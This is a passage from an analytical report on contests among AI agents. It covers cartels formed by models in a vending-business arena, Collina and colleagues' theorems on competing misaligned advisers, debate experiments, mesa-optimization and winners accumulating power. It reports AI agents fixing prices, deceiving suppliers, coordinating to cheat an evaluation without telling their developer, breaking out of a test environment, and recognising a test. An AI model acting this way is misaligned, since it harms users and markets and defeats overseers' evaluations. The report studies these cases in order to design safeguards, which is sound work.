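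Sol's betrayal also shows that models able to collude don't necessarily keep colluding. Cartels among these models don't always collapse, however. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, though less than earlier models had. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was later the only model to propose fixing prices in games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

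The results changed sharply again in September. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers four games among the three models in its title, and no model colluded in any of them. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its games.

Four games without a cartel are weak evidence, because if games like these produced a cartel half of the time, four in a row without one would still happen about 6 percent of the time. The thirty refusals are better evidence, although they all come from one model. The models were not honest in general, since all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous supplier had charged those lower amounts.

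The Arena has almost every condition on Drexler's list that makes collusion easier. It has three sellers, free email, visible prices and a new decision every day for a year. The change between July and September therefore came from the models, most likely from differences in how their developers had trained them, and not from a better-designed market. The next release could reverse that change, and a sponsor who had relied on entrants refusing to collude would have no protection of its own.

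Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In November, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had recognized the single-player version of the test and remembered details from the paper about it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the result, adds that the model took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners weren't real. Nothing suggests that Opus 5.5 refused to join cartels for this reason, but a model that suspects a test might well behave better than it would in a real market.

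### Agents that were supposed to be alone

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated coordinated to cheat an evaluation, and that some risked their own scores to do so.

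OpenAI had given the agents separate environments and intended them to work independently, but they still found a way to cooperate. Limited communication is one of the conditions Drexler relies on most, and it was missing here, although the designers presumably thought they had it. A sponsor that wants secret entries and separate entrants should test the separation, just as it tests the scoring rule.

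The large number of agents didn't prevent the cheating either. Large numbers prevent collusion only when every agent has to take part, and here any group of agents could help each other without the consent of the rest. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the investigators found only a handful of agents that considered telling OpenAI, and none that did. In the DeepMind study, by contrast, several agents had objected or filed reports. A design that depends on one honest system among many therefore can't assume that there will be one.

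The incident is less clear as evidence of loyalty. Some agents risked their own results to benefit others, so the assumption behind the thresholds of 0.80 and 0.95, that each entrant wants only its own prize, plainly failed for those agents. But Axios reports that the agents recruited for such sacrifices were often ones that thought they had already spoiled their chances or were close to the end of their runs. One judged that its own utility was "maybe already near zero", and an agent with so little to lose doesn't need much loyalty to make a sacrifice.

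According to Greenblatt, most of the agents also ran on the same internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. Their readiness to help each other may have come from that similarity, their shared training, or having the same problem to solve. Agents from several competing companies might have behaved differently.

Above all, each of these agents had its own task and its own score, so one agent's success took nothing away from another's. An agent lost little by sharing a way to cheat, and it could expect useful help in return. In a contest with a single prize, an entrant who shares a winning exploit with 19 rivals cuts its chance of winning from near certainty to one in twenty. We can't tell from the incident how many agents would still share it under those conditions. To find out, somebody would have to run agents from several developers against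 each other for a prize that only one could win, give them a way to communicate, and count how many used it to help a rival.

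## When rivals with different goals serve the user

Even if competing AIs never collude, all of them may have goals that differ from the user's. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that, under certain conditions, a user does nearly as well with several misaligned AIs as with one AI that shares her goals exactly.

### Biases that cancel

The main example is a doctor who consults AI advisers sponsored by drug companies. Each adviser aims to help the patient but also favours its sponsor's drug.

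Suppose every patient needs one of two drugs, A or B. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.4. The maker of each drug has its own adviser, which values the patient's health as the doctor does but gains an extra 0.3 when the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. When a patient needs B, adviser A therefore still prefers that the doctor prescribe A, which is worth 0.7 to it, rather than B, which is worth 0.6.

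| Patient needs | Patient gets | Doctor | Adviser A | Adviser B | Advisers' average, minus 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A | B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| B | A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Exactly one adviser gets the extra 0.3 each time, so the advisers' average is always 0.15 above the doctor's value. Subtracting 0.15 from this average recovers the doctor's values exactly, although neither adviser shares them.

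In general, let u(a, y) be the user's utility when she takes action a in situation y, and let U_1 to U_k be the utilities of the k AIs. The condition is that some weights w_1 to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to no more than 1, and some constant c satisfy

|w_1·U_1(a, y) + … + w_k·U_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every situation. The error ε should be small. In the example it is zero, with both weights at one half and c at −0.15. Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages of some functions their convex hull, so Collina and colleagues describe the user's utility as lying in or near the convex hull of the AIs' utilities.

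### A bias that both advisers share

Now suppose there is a third kind of patient, who needs no drug. Prescribing nothing is worth 0.6 to the doctor for these patients and 0.4 for the others. Each adviser also gains an extra 0.1 from any prescription, perhaps because both makers benefit when doctors prescribe more.

For a healthy patient, an adviser now gets 0.8 from its own maker's drug, 0.5 from the rival's and 0.6 from no drug. The two advisers' average is 0.65 for either drug and 0.6 for none, so it favours treating a healthy patient. Different weights don't help, because both advisers are biased towards treatment. The closest fit gives them both zero weight and uses a constant of 0.5, with an error of 0.1. The theorems below allow the doctor to lose up to twice the error, or 0.2, which is the whole difference between a right and a wrong prescription.

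The doctor may still get good advice without the guarantee. Each adviser would rather a healthy patient get no drug than the rival's, so it has a reason to expose the rival's needless prescriptions.

That reason disappears if each adviser instead gains the same 0.3 from any prescription, whoever makes the drug. Both could then recommend a randomly chosen drug for every healthy patient, and neither would gain by being more honest. If the three kinds of patient are equally common, two thirds of the recommendations are right. The doctor does best by following them, even knowing that a third of patients will get a drug they don't need.

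### Committing to a way of answering

In the full model, each AI's developer first commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how the AI will reply to any message given what it knows. Releasing a model with fixed weights is one such commitment. The user sees the rules and decides how to question the AIs. When a case then arises, she talks to them and acts. Everyone's utility depends on her action and the situation.

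The developers are in equilibrium when none of them could gain by changing its own AI's rule while the others keep theirs. Collina and colleagues compare the user's utility in equilibrium with what she would get from one perfectly aligned AI with the same information. Their three main results all assume the weighted-sum condition and hold in every equilibrium.

| What the user does | Further assumption | Most she can lose |
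|---|---|---|
| Talks to every AI and takes the best action given what she learns | An aligned AI could teach her the best action in every case | 2ε |
| States her beliefs honestly, and usually but not always takes the action that looks best | Her information and the AIs' partly substitute for each other | 2ε, plus losses from imperfect estimates and imperfect choices |
| Tries every AI, then uses only the best one | None | 2ε |

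The result in the middle row is meant for more realistic users, but its extra losses shrink extremely slowly. With ten possible actions, the paper's formula requires more than a hundred trillion trillion rounds of conversation to reduce the two extra losses to roughly 0.1 each. Real conversations may well do better, but the formula provides no useful guarantee for them.

### Picking one AI after a trial

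The result in the last row is closest to a prize contest, and its proof is short. Let V be the user's average utility in equilibrium, and let V* be the utility a perfectly aligned AI would give her. Suppose V is below V*.

Any of the AIs could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use. The user would then pick that AI and get V*, whichever one had switched. In equilibrium, no AI gains from this switch. If you multiply each AI's change in utility by its weight and add them up, the total can't be positive either. But the weighted sum tracks the user's utility to within ε before the switch and to within ε after it, so her utility can't rise by more than 2ε. This means that

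V ≥ V* − 2ε.

Put the other way round, if the user were losing more than 2ε, at least one AI would gain by giving her better advice.

The AIs in this model care about what the user does, whether or not she picks them, and there is no prize for being picked. Adding a prize should strengthen the result, because an unchosen AI that switched to better advice would also win the prize. However, the model also leaves out compute costs, which give contest entrants a reason to do less work.

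The argument depends on the AIs responding to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, each of whom plans as if the other didn't exist. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. Without further evidence the judge would convict everyone, so the prosecutor, who wants convictions, reveals nothing. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, but says the same of half the guilty ones. A defendant described as innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits when the odds are even.

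The judge is right two thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everybody. Yet the judge's utility is exactly the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the condition holds. By the theorem, the judge would reach the right verdict every time if each lawyer took the other into account. A user who consults AIs built for separate purposes may therefore gain less than one whose advisers know they have rivals.

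### Testing the weighted sum

Collina and colleagues tested whether real AIs might meet the condition by trying to match a target set of judgements with weighted sums of AI judgements. They chose the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest.

One test used 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. The target was the scores GPT-4.1 mini gave when told to judge like an ordinary person, and the AIs were the same model given 100 rewordings of that instruction. Another test used film ratings from MovieLens. The target was real viewers' average ratings, and the AIs were 100 film fans, each created with a differently worded prompt.

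| | ETHICS | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in squared error, best weighted sum against best single AI | 52% | 75% |
| Equivalent drop in typical error | 31% | 50% |
| AIs with a weight above zero | about 18 | about 26 |

A plain average did worse than the best single AI on MovieLens, so the choice of weights matters. The user doesn't need to know the weights in the selection game, since they appear only in the proof.

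ETHICS is an easy test because one model produced both the target and the imitations. A bias in that model would appear in both, so comparing them would not reveal it. MovieLens is a more convincing test because its target came from people.

A third test used OpinionQA, which contains answers to American opinion surveys from people and from nine language models. For 50 randomly chosen people in each of four surveys, the best weighted sum of the models' answers came closer to the person's answers than any single model did, and the fit generally improved as more models were added. All of these errors are averages, but the theorems require the error to be small in every case.

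The team also computed equilibria in small markets of up to five or six AIs. Two markets were artificial, and the other was built from the tastes of MovieLens users who especially liked one genre. In each, the AIs took turns changing their advice to win the user over. Her utility sometimes equalled the theoretical minimum but never fell below it. In most cases, adding a second AI raised her utility significantly.

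One of the artificial markets, for example, has three situations, each with a different best action worth 0.92 to the user, and a safe action that is always worth 0.78. The first AI gains by revealing the best action in the first situation, but prefers the safe action in the other two. If the situations are equally likely, the user gets an average of 0.827 from this AI alone. A second AI gains by revealing the best action in the second situation. The two compete by offering more honest advice until the user's average reaches 0.873. A third AI, which gains by revealing the best action in the third situation, raises the average to 0.92, the most the user could get.

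### Many users with different goals

A single AI often serves people who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to this case and finds that it depends on whether an AI can treat each user differently.

Suppose one AI gains 1 point if Ann makes the right choice and 3 points if Ben gives up and does nothing. A rival AI gains 1 point if Ben makes the right choice and 3 points if Ann gives up. If each AI can answer Ann and Ben differently, the first will inform Ann and the second will inform Ben. If everyone gets the same answers, informing Ann also informs Ben, so the first AI would lose 3 points to gain 1. The second faces the same trade-off. In equilibrium, both stay silent, so Ann and Ben learn nothing.

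With personal rules, every user gets nearly what an aligned AI would give her, in every equilibrium. This holds if each AI's utility is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility is close to a weighted sum of the parts that concern her. The AIs may also know different things, but then the comparison is with an aligned AI that knows only what they all know. Not every AI has to meet the condition, as long as some group of them does.

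This defence of personalization is slightly surprising, because personalization also lets an AI manipulate each person separately. A lone provider could exploit its users this way, but by the theorem, competition between rivals prevents it. Similarly, shops that can quote each customer a separate price may end up undercutting each other for every customer.

If every user must get the same rule, a guarantee requires more. Each AI's utility has to be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and the guarantee also depends on further assumptions about what each AI can reveal. Even then, one new user with unusual goals can ruin the outcome for everyone else. With personal rules, the original users keep their guarantees when someone new joins. A sponsor who publishes one winning model for everyone to use is in the weaker position of having a single shared rule.

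On OpinionQA, where the users were groups of Americans with different political views, the fitting error for this stricter condition was 30 to 40 percent larger. The guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when an AI gives little weight to some group. For the group each model served worst, this factor was about 7 for the best single model and above 10,000 for the worst. A factor of 7 would turn an error of 0.02 into a possible loss of 0.28. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced the factors.

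### Keeping to the rule

Binding commitment is easier to enforce in a contest than in a market. A contest sponsor can keep running the winning program unchanged, while a company that sells access to an AI can update it after the customer has signed. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their model fits agents with fixed weights better than agents that remember and change.

An AI with fixed weights could also give good advice during the trial and bad advice later, if it can tell the two apart. Its rule would not have changed, but the user would have misjudged it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well this might work. In one experiment, an AI adviser argued for the right answer to four questions in a row, and people saw each time that it had been right. When it then argued for a wrong answer,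 it still persuaded people well above chance, though this condition had only 24 participants.

### Knowing which AI is best

The selection result depends on the user working out how much each AI would help her. Jones's team tested a similar ability by giving people AI advisers that were always right or always wrong on science, logic and probability questions.

| Share of the time people followed the adviser | Always right | Always wrong |
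|---|---|---|
| Told the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, people couldn't tell a perfect adviser from a useless one. The questions were deliberately hard, so people had little knowledge to check the advice against, but that is also when people most need advice.

A sponsor with a good test is like the people who got feedback. One who judges by impressions is more like the people who didn't, and the AIs then have a reason to improve the impression they make. El and Zou's models learned to do that when training rewarded them for winning over an audience. The theorem would still apply to whatever the sponsor measures, but its guarantee would cover the score, not the true value.

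### Collusion and common biases

In an equilibrium, no AI can gain by changing its rule alone, but the AIs could still collude, as some AI agents have done in experiments. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that Gentzkow and Kamenica had already identified conditions under which competing advisers reveal at least as much as colluding ones.

The weighted-sum condition gives the user some protection. If it holds exactly, no agreement can make every AI with a positive weight better off and the user worse off, because the weighted sum would have to rise and fall at once. In the two-drug example, the makers can't both gain by misleading the doctor, even if one pays the other, because a bad prescription costs one maker more than the other gains.

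This protection fails when the AIs share an interest that the user doesn't have. In the example with healthy patients, the makers could both profit by agreeing to recommend more drugs. Contest entrants who all want to spend less on compute also share such an interest. An AI might also go along with an agreement that harms it if the others threaten to punish it for refusing.

The most serious doubt is about shared biases. Collina and colleagues suggest that developers might all try to match the user's goals and make random errors, which would average out across enough AIs. With ten actions and ten situations, by their formula, it would take 415 independent AIs to be 95 percent sure of an error no larger than 0.1, which still allows a loss of 0.2. But real models aren't independent, and they often choose the same wrong answers.

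Many models share a bias toward flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 people who talked to an AI about decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. Given the same opening messages, 54 other models from eight companies were about as sycophantic on average. A user can't remove such a bias by averaging these models, whatever weights she gives them.

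Yet the advice did more good than harm. It moved people away from their initial inclination by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer. People also didn't prefer a version that flattered them more, so competition for users may not make this bias worse. A shared bias can evidently be small compared with the information that comes with it. A shared preference for something users can't easily notice, such as their relying on AI more often, could be harder to detect and correct.

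### Two AIs in a debate

Debate also relies on rivalry between AIs, but debaters try to be declared the winner, while the AIs in Collina's model try to influence what the user does and may share some goals. So instead of the weighted-sum condition, debate needs lies to be harder to defend than to refute, and a judge who can follow the refutation.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known developments in science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. When a single AI argued for one answer, their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0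 percent, though that fall could also be due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a form of debate in which one AI proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem and another, the critic, decides whether to agree. A weaker AI then judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat its objections as testimony instead of checking them.

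Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a sponsor could get most of the benefit by asking one capable rival for a single critique of the leading entry, provided someone checks the critique.

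## Whether the contest or its winner becomes the single optimizer

A sponsor can run a contest with hundreds of honest, competing entrants and still end up depending on one optimizer. The contest itself might behave like an agent, the winning entry might be an agent, or the same entrant might win so often that its rivals give up.

### A search without a plan

A contest searches for high scores, but so do many things that nobody would call agents. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), the AI researcher Abram Demski sorts optimizers into two rough groups. A selection process can try any option, find out how good it is and then try another, and only its final choice matters. A filter that rejects faulty parts is a simple example, and natural selection is a far more powerful one because it repeats. A control process gets only one path. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by what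 its sensors pick up. Each turn it makes changes which turns it can make next.

By this test, a contest with a single prize is a selection process. The organizers of the kernel contest could run all 245 submissions on the same type of chip, and a slow kernel did no harm because nobody had to use it. The procedure had no model of the world, no plan for the following year, and no power to install anything.

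The contest did exert steady pressure towards a higher score, which can do damage even if nothing plans it. Demski points out that plants achieve complicated things with no apparent internal representation of a target, and that such a process could be severely misaligned without plotting against anyone. A monthly contest for sales copy, scored only on sales, might push entrants towards deception, much as El and Zou's training did. But the sponsor could end that pressure by changing how entries are scored, and nothing in the contest would have anticipated the change or tried to prevent it.

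The distinction is less clear when a contest repeats and the sponsor uses every winner. Demski counts choosing among slot machines with unknown odds as control, even though the odds never change, because each pull wins or loses real money as well as giving the gambler information. A sponsor who installs each week's winning program on its live servers is in a similar position. The contest also has a kind of memory if winners carry money or methods into the next round.

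Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes markets as two nested processes. Firms plan quickly but may pursue the wrong goal, and bankruptcy slowly removes those that do. A contest could discipline its entrants the same way, but only if its score is as hard to fake as solvency.

### A market that learns although its traders don't

Prediction markets come closer to acting like a single agent. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved that under certain assumptions, a market's price changes exactly as a rational person's beliefs would.

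Every trader is assumed to follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth of a trader's money. If a token priced at m pays $1 when some event happens, a trader who puts the event's probability at p, above m, bets a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money that it will happen. If p is below m, the trader bets a fraction (m − p)/m that it won't.

For example, two traders start with $50 each, and one always puts the probability of an event at 80 percent while the other always says 40. The price that balances their bets is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money, which is 60 cents. The optimist bets half their money and the pessimist bets a third. If the event happens, the optimist has $66.67 and the pessimist $33.33, so the next price is about 67 cents.

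Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, gives the same numbers. Someone who initially thought each trader equally likely to be right would now give the optimist a probability of 0.5 × 0.8/0.6, or two thirds, and would forecast the next event at 67 percent. The market makes the same update by moving money from one trader to the other, without either of them changing their mind.

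It also learns quickly. Let a forecaster's loss each round be −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Over any number of rounds, the market's total loss L exceeds the best trader's total loss by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's starting share of the money. The proof takes one line. A trader with total loss K ends up with a share of

w·e^(L − K),

and no share can be larger than 1. If the best trader began as one of a hundred equals, the market's extra loss is at most 4.6 in total. Spread over 1,000 rounds, that is less than 0.005 a round, whereas a forecaster who always said 50 percent would lose 0.69 a round.

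A drawback of the same formula is that it can make the market accurate by giving one trader nearly all the influence. A trader's share of the money grows exponentially with how much better it predicts than the market. If the event happens in eight of ten rounds, the optimist ends up with 97 percent of the money and the price is 79 cents, almost exactly the optimist's forecast.

A market only forecasts, but under futarchy its forecasts would also decide policy. If a program automatically carried out whichever policy had the better price, the arrangement would combine beliefs, an objective and the power to act, which is most of what makes something an agent. It would still evaluate each policy separately and wouldn't plan across decisions, but a trader with 97 percent of the money could do that planning. The proof doesn't cover such a trader, because it assumes that traders ignore their own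 effect on the price.

### What kind of program wins

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer more strictly than this report has so far. A system qualifies only if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because a designer searched for a shape that would keep water in the bottle and the cap itself does no searching. A winning kernel doesn't search either, though the coding agent that wrote it does.

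"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" warns that training is itself a search, and that it may find a network that runs a search of its own. That network's objective would be whatever happened to produce good results in training. In the paper's toy example, a developer rewards an agent for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a blue door. An agent trained on kernel contests might similarly have learned to write fast programs or to raise the score, and these goals lead to different behavior only when the scoring rule has a flaw.

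Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when a program with its own search should win. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit is enough to rule out half of the remaining candidates. A developer has P bits to spend on a program that will face N tasks, each of which needs a completely different approach. Building in the ability to do x bits of search on the spot costs f(x). The developer spreads the rest over all the tasks, so each task receives

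(P − f(x))/N + x.

The budget is 1,000 bits, and the ability to do 10 bits of search uses 500 of them.

| Different tasks | Bits per task, fixed rules only | Bits per task, with its own search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 50 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |

Fixed rules outperform search until the number of tasks becomes large. In a contest for one kernel, the sponsor therefore has little reason to prefer an entry that searches while it runs, but has a strong reason to do so in a contest for the best general-purpose agent, judged on unfamiliar tasks. This is awkward for sponsors because the fresh, varied tests that favor search are also one of the best protections against overfitting.

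The contest supplies only a small part of the pressure toward planners. Picking one entry out of 300 is about 8 bits of selection, which is far too little to create a planner from scratch but enough to pick out one that a developer's training has already produced. Developers who see planners winning will probably train more of them. Hubinger and colleagues also say they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. A chess program, for instance, searches millions of positions but has no goals outside the game.

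### Agents, tools and bounded tasks

A sponsor could try to admit only tools, meaning systems that answer questions and leave every action to people. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will beat them. Customers mostly want results, and advice on how to get them is a poor substitute. Agents should also give better answers, because they can choose which data to study, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best agent can't do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always act as a tool by declining to act, provided it has had enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

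The results of the 2026 contests support his claim about performance. Successful entrants such as the Washington team's agents and Aiden ran experiments and used the results to choose the next ones. A system that had to write a kernel without running one would probably have finished far behind. So the leading entries in an open contest will usually come from agents, even if the sponsor would prefer otherwise.

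Gwern's proof doesn't establish what those agents will pursue, and Drexler disagrees with the usual fears about their goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself, protect its goals and acquire intelligence, technology and resources. Drexler replies that this holds only for goals that extend indefinitely into the future. A system that has to deliver a kernel by Friday gains nothing from resources that arrive later. He also expects strong optimization to make systems narrower if developers count computing costs against them, just as a race car has no room for a busload of passengers.

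A narrow subject doesn't by itself limit an agent's goal. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that a system trying to play the best possible chess could have a use for converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. A deadline and a budget limit the goal. A contest has both, but they limit an agent only if it treats the next contest as a separate task. An agent that keeps notes from one season to the next, or that expects its owner to reward a long winning streak, may have a reason to plan beyond the current contest.

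The race car is also a poor comparison for today's entrants. Their owners start with a general base model and give it instructions about kernels, rather than building a kernel-writing model from scratch. The base model can also negotiate, write emails and look for security holes. These unneeded abilities add no cost, so competition doesn't remove them.

The record of such agents is mixed so far. Aiden planned over several weeks, but only in pursuit of one score. The agents in OpenAI's July incident also had bounded tasks, yet they got around the barriers between them to cheat. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites an earlier case in which OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. It argues that training AIs to be more effective also makes them more driven.

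Neither case is good evidence of a goal that outlasts the task, but both suggest that an agent with a limited goal may use means its developers never intended to allow. Drexler's argument about deadlines doesn't rule this out, so a sponsor who relies on bounded tasks should also restrict what an entrant can access while it works.

### When one entrant keeps winning

An entrant can accumulate power without planning to. Start with ten equal entrants that reinvest everything they earn, and let one of them grow 10 percent faster per round than the others. After t rounds, its share of the total is

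1.1^t/(1.1^t + 9).

The winner's share is 22 percent after 10 rounds, half after about 23, and 93 percent after 50. Starting with a hundred entrants instead of ten only delays the halfway point to about round 48.

A head start is much less serious. An entrant that begins 10 percent ahead of nine others and grows at the same rate keeps 10.9 percent of the total indefinitely. The danger comes from prizes that make the next win easier. In the kernel contest, for example, a winner could use the graphics card it won to test more kernels. Cash prizes also buy compute, and a winner may attract customers and skilled staff and gain better data about which methods work.

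Nobody has measured how fast this compounding happens in contests among AI agents, and 10 percent a round is only an illustration. An agent can also take the lead without greater wealth. Aiden set the most records in Parameter Golf with only a small share of the compute, so a limit on compute would hardly have held it back.

A sponsor can slow the compounding by giving weaker entrants more resources. In the table, the sponsor collects a fixed percentage of every entrant's resources after each round and divides the total equally among all ten. The leader still grows 10 percent faster than the rest between collections.

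| Resources shared out each round | Leader's eventual share |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 20% | 15% |

Even modest sharing makes a large difference because it gives the others something new to build on. A sponsor cannot tax an owner's money, but it can get part of the same effect by granting every entrant equal compute and paying newcomers' costs. Newcomers are especially important if the regular entrants have all settled on the same methods.

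Capping the compute each entrant may use works more directly, because a richer entrant then can't buy more search. But the sponsor has to be able to verify what entrants use, and an owner can evade the cap by entering under several names. Barring recent winners from the prize would stop them from using one prize to win the next, but they might then keep their best work to themselves. The sponsor could also offer a prize that is hard to reinvest, such as a medal or a donation to a charity the winner chooses. That may suit hobbyists and university teams better than companies that have to pay for their compute.

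Any of these measures can reduce the quality of what the sponsor gets. If the market in the earlier example limited each trader to 75 percent of the money, the price could never rise above 70 cents, even if the optimist's forecast of 80 percent kept proving accurate. Beygelzimer and colleagues found a milder trade-off when they simulated 100 traders who bet only a fifth of what the Kelly rule recommends. After 150 rounds, the money was spread much more evenly than Bayes' rule would have spread it, but the price kept swinging with recent results, whereas the price among full Kelly bettors tracked the true record closely.

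That drawback may be worth accepting, because a sponsor with no other entrants left can't easily replace a winner that turns out to be untrustworthy. A leader's record is also weak evidence of how it will handle new kinds of problems. If the event's true probability suddenly fell to 40 percent, the two-trader market would need several rounds to recover, because the trader whose beliefs fit the new conditions would hold only 3 percent of the money.

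### Members with a veto

Separate entrants can also become a single optimizer by agreement. They might collude, or they might agree openly and with good intentions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, once argued that a group could avoid this if every member had a veto. He and David Lorell set out the argument and then retract it in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023).

One example is two friends sharing a pizza. They start with one topping, and people offer to swap it for another. The friends accept a swap only if both prefer it.

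| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they'll make that swap. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Nobody can exploit them by leading them in a circle of swaps and charging a small fee for each, because every swap they accept leaves both better off.

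When two agents can each veto a change of pizza topping, there may be no single utility function that describes their choices as a pair. If the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but won't swap either for anchovy, or anchovy for either, a utility function would have to value all three equally, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. A group with vetoes can therefore be efficient, in the sense that nobody can drain it of money, without being a single utility-maximizing agent. This supports Drexler's claim that a group of rational systems needn't form a single rational system.

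The friends' vetoes make them miss out on gains. Suppose that half of the time they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy, and the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. Their vetoes block both swaps, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If John gives up his veto on the first swap and David gives up his on the second, they get anchovy half of the time and pepperoni the other half, and both averages rise by 0.5.

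Both therefore have a reason to sign a contract giving up those vetoes. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single agent would. If the two kinds of offer aren't equally common, the contract can use a lottery to decide how often each veto lapses, so that anchovy turns up as often as before and pepperoni replaces only mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximizers has an incentive to become a single utility maximizer.

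Petersen disputes part of this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). An agent with no preference between some pairs of options can compare whole plans instead of single swaps and discard any plan that is worse than another available one. It would see that accepting anchovy leads to pepperoni and take both swaps without ever ranking anchovy against either of the other toppings. Petersen proves that agents who choose this way avoid foreseeable losses, even under uncertainty. When unforeseen options appear, an agent's past choices may fill in some of its missing preferences, but Petersen proves a permanent limit on how many.

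The reply works better for one agent than for a group. John would have to accept anchovy, the topping he likes least, and trust David not to veto the change to pepperoni afterwards. David would have good reason to veto it unless he had made a binding promise, which would again require a contract between the friends. Wentworth and Lorell also list several things that could prevent a deal, including disagreement about which offers are coming or how to split the gains.

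A contract that benefits everyone who signs it can harm people who had no say in it, and the sponsor of a contest among AI systems may be one of them. If two AI reviewers can each block a plan, the sponsor should stop them from trading their vetoes. Human reviewers can be tempted to make the same trade.

### Who sets the score, owns the models and carries out the plan

The person who writes the scoring rule directs every entrant at once. A sponsor who added energy use to the score of a kernel contest would change what hundreds of teams worked on the next day, without persuading any of them. Neutral rules limit this power only if someone other than the sponsor can object when the rules change.

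A winner can also acquire some of that power. Deep Funding's organizers reused past winners' work to screen projects, set opening prices and suggest answers to jurors. Reusing successful work saves effort, and nobody appears to have planned it as a transfer of authority, but it let winners influence which projects competed for money and how jurors saw them. A sponsor can avoid this by barring past winners, and systems that share their base model, from screening entries or preparing material for jurors.

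A company that supplies the base model for most of the entries has a different kind of control. It can raise the model's price, update it or withdraw it during a contest, which affects all those entries at once. It may also gain the most from repeated contests. In the spending model, 20 entrants competing for a prize of 100 spend a total of 95 on compute. If they all buy it from one company, that company takes in 95 a round, whoever wins, while the entrants share a profit of 5. Limits on individual entrants don't prevent this. The sponsor could limit the number of entries per supplier, or favour models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw once others have copies.

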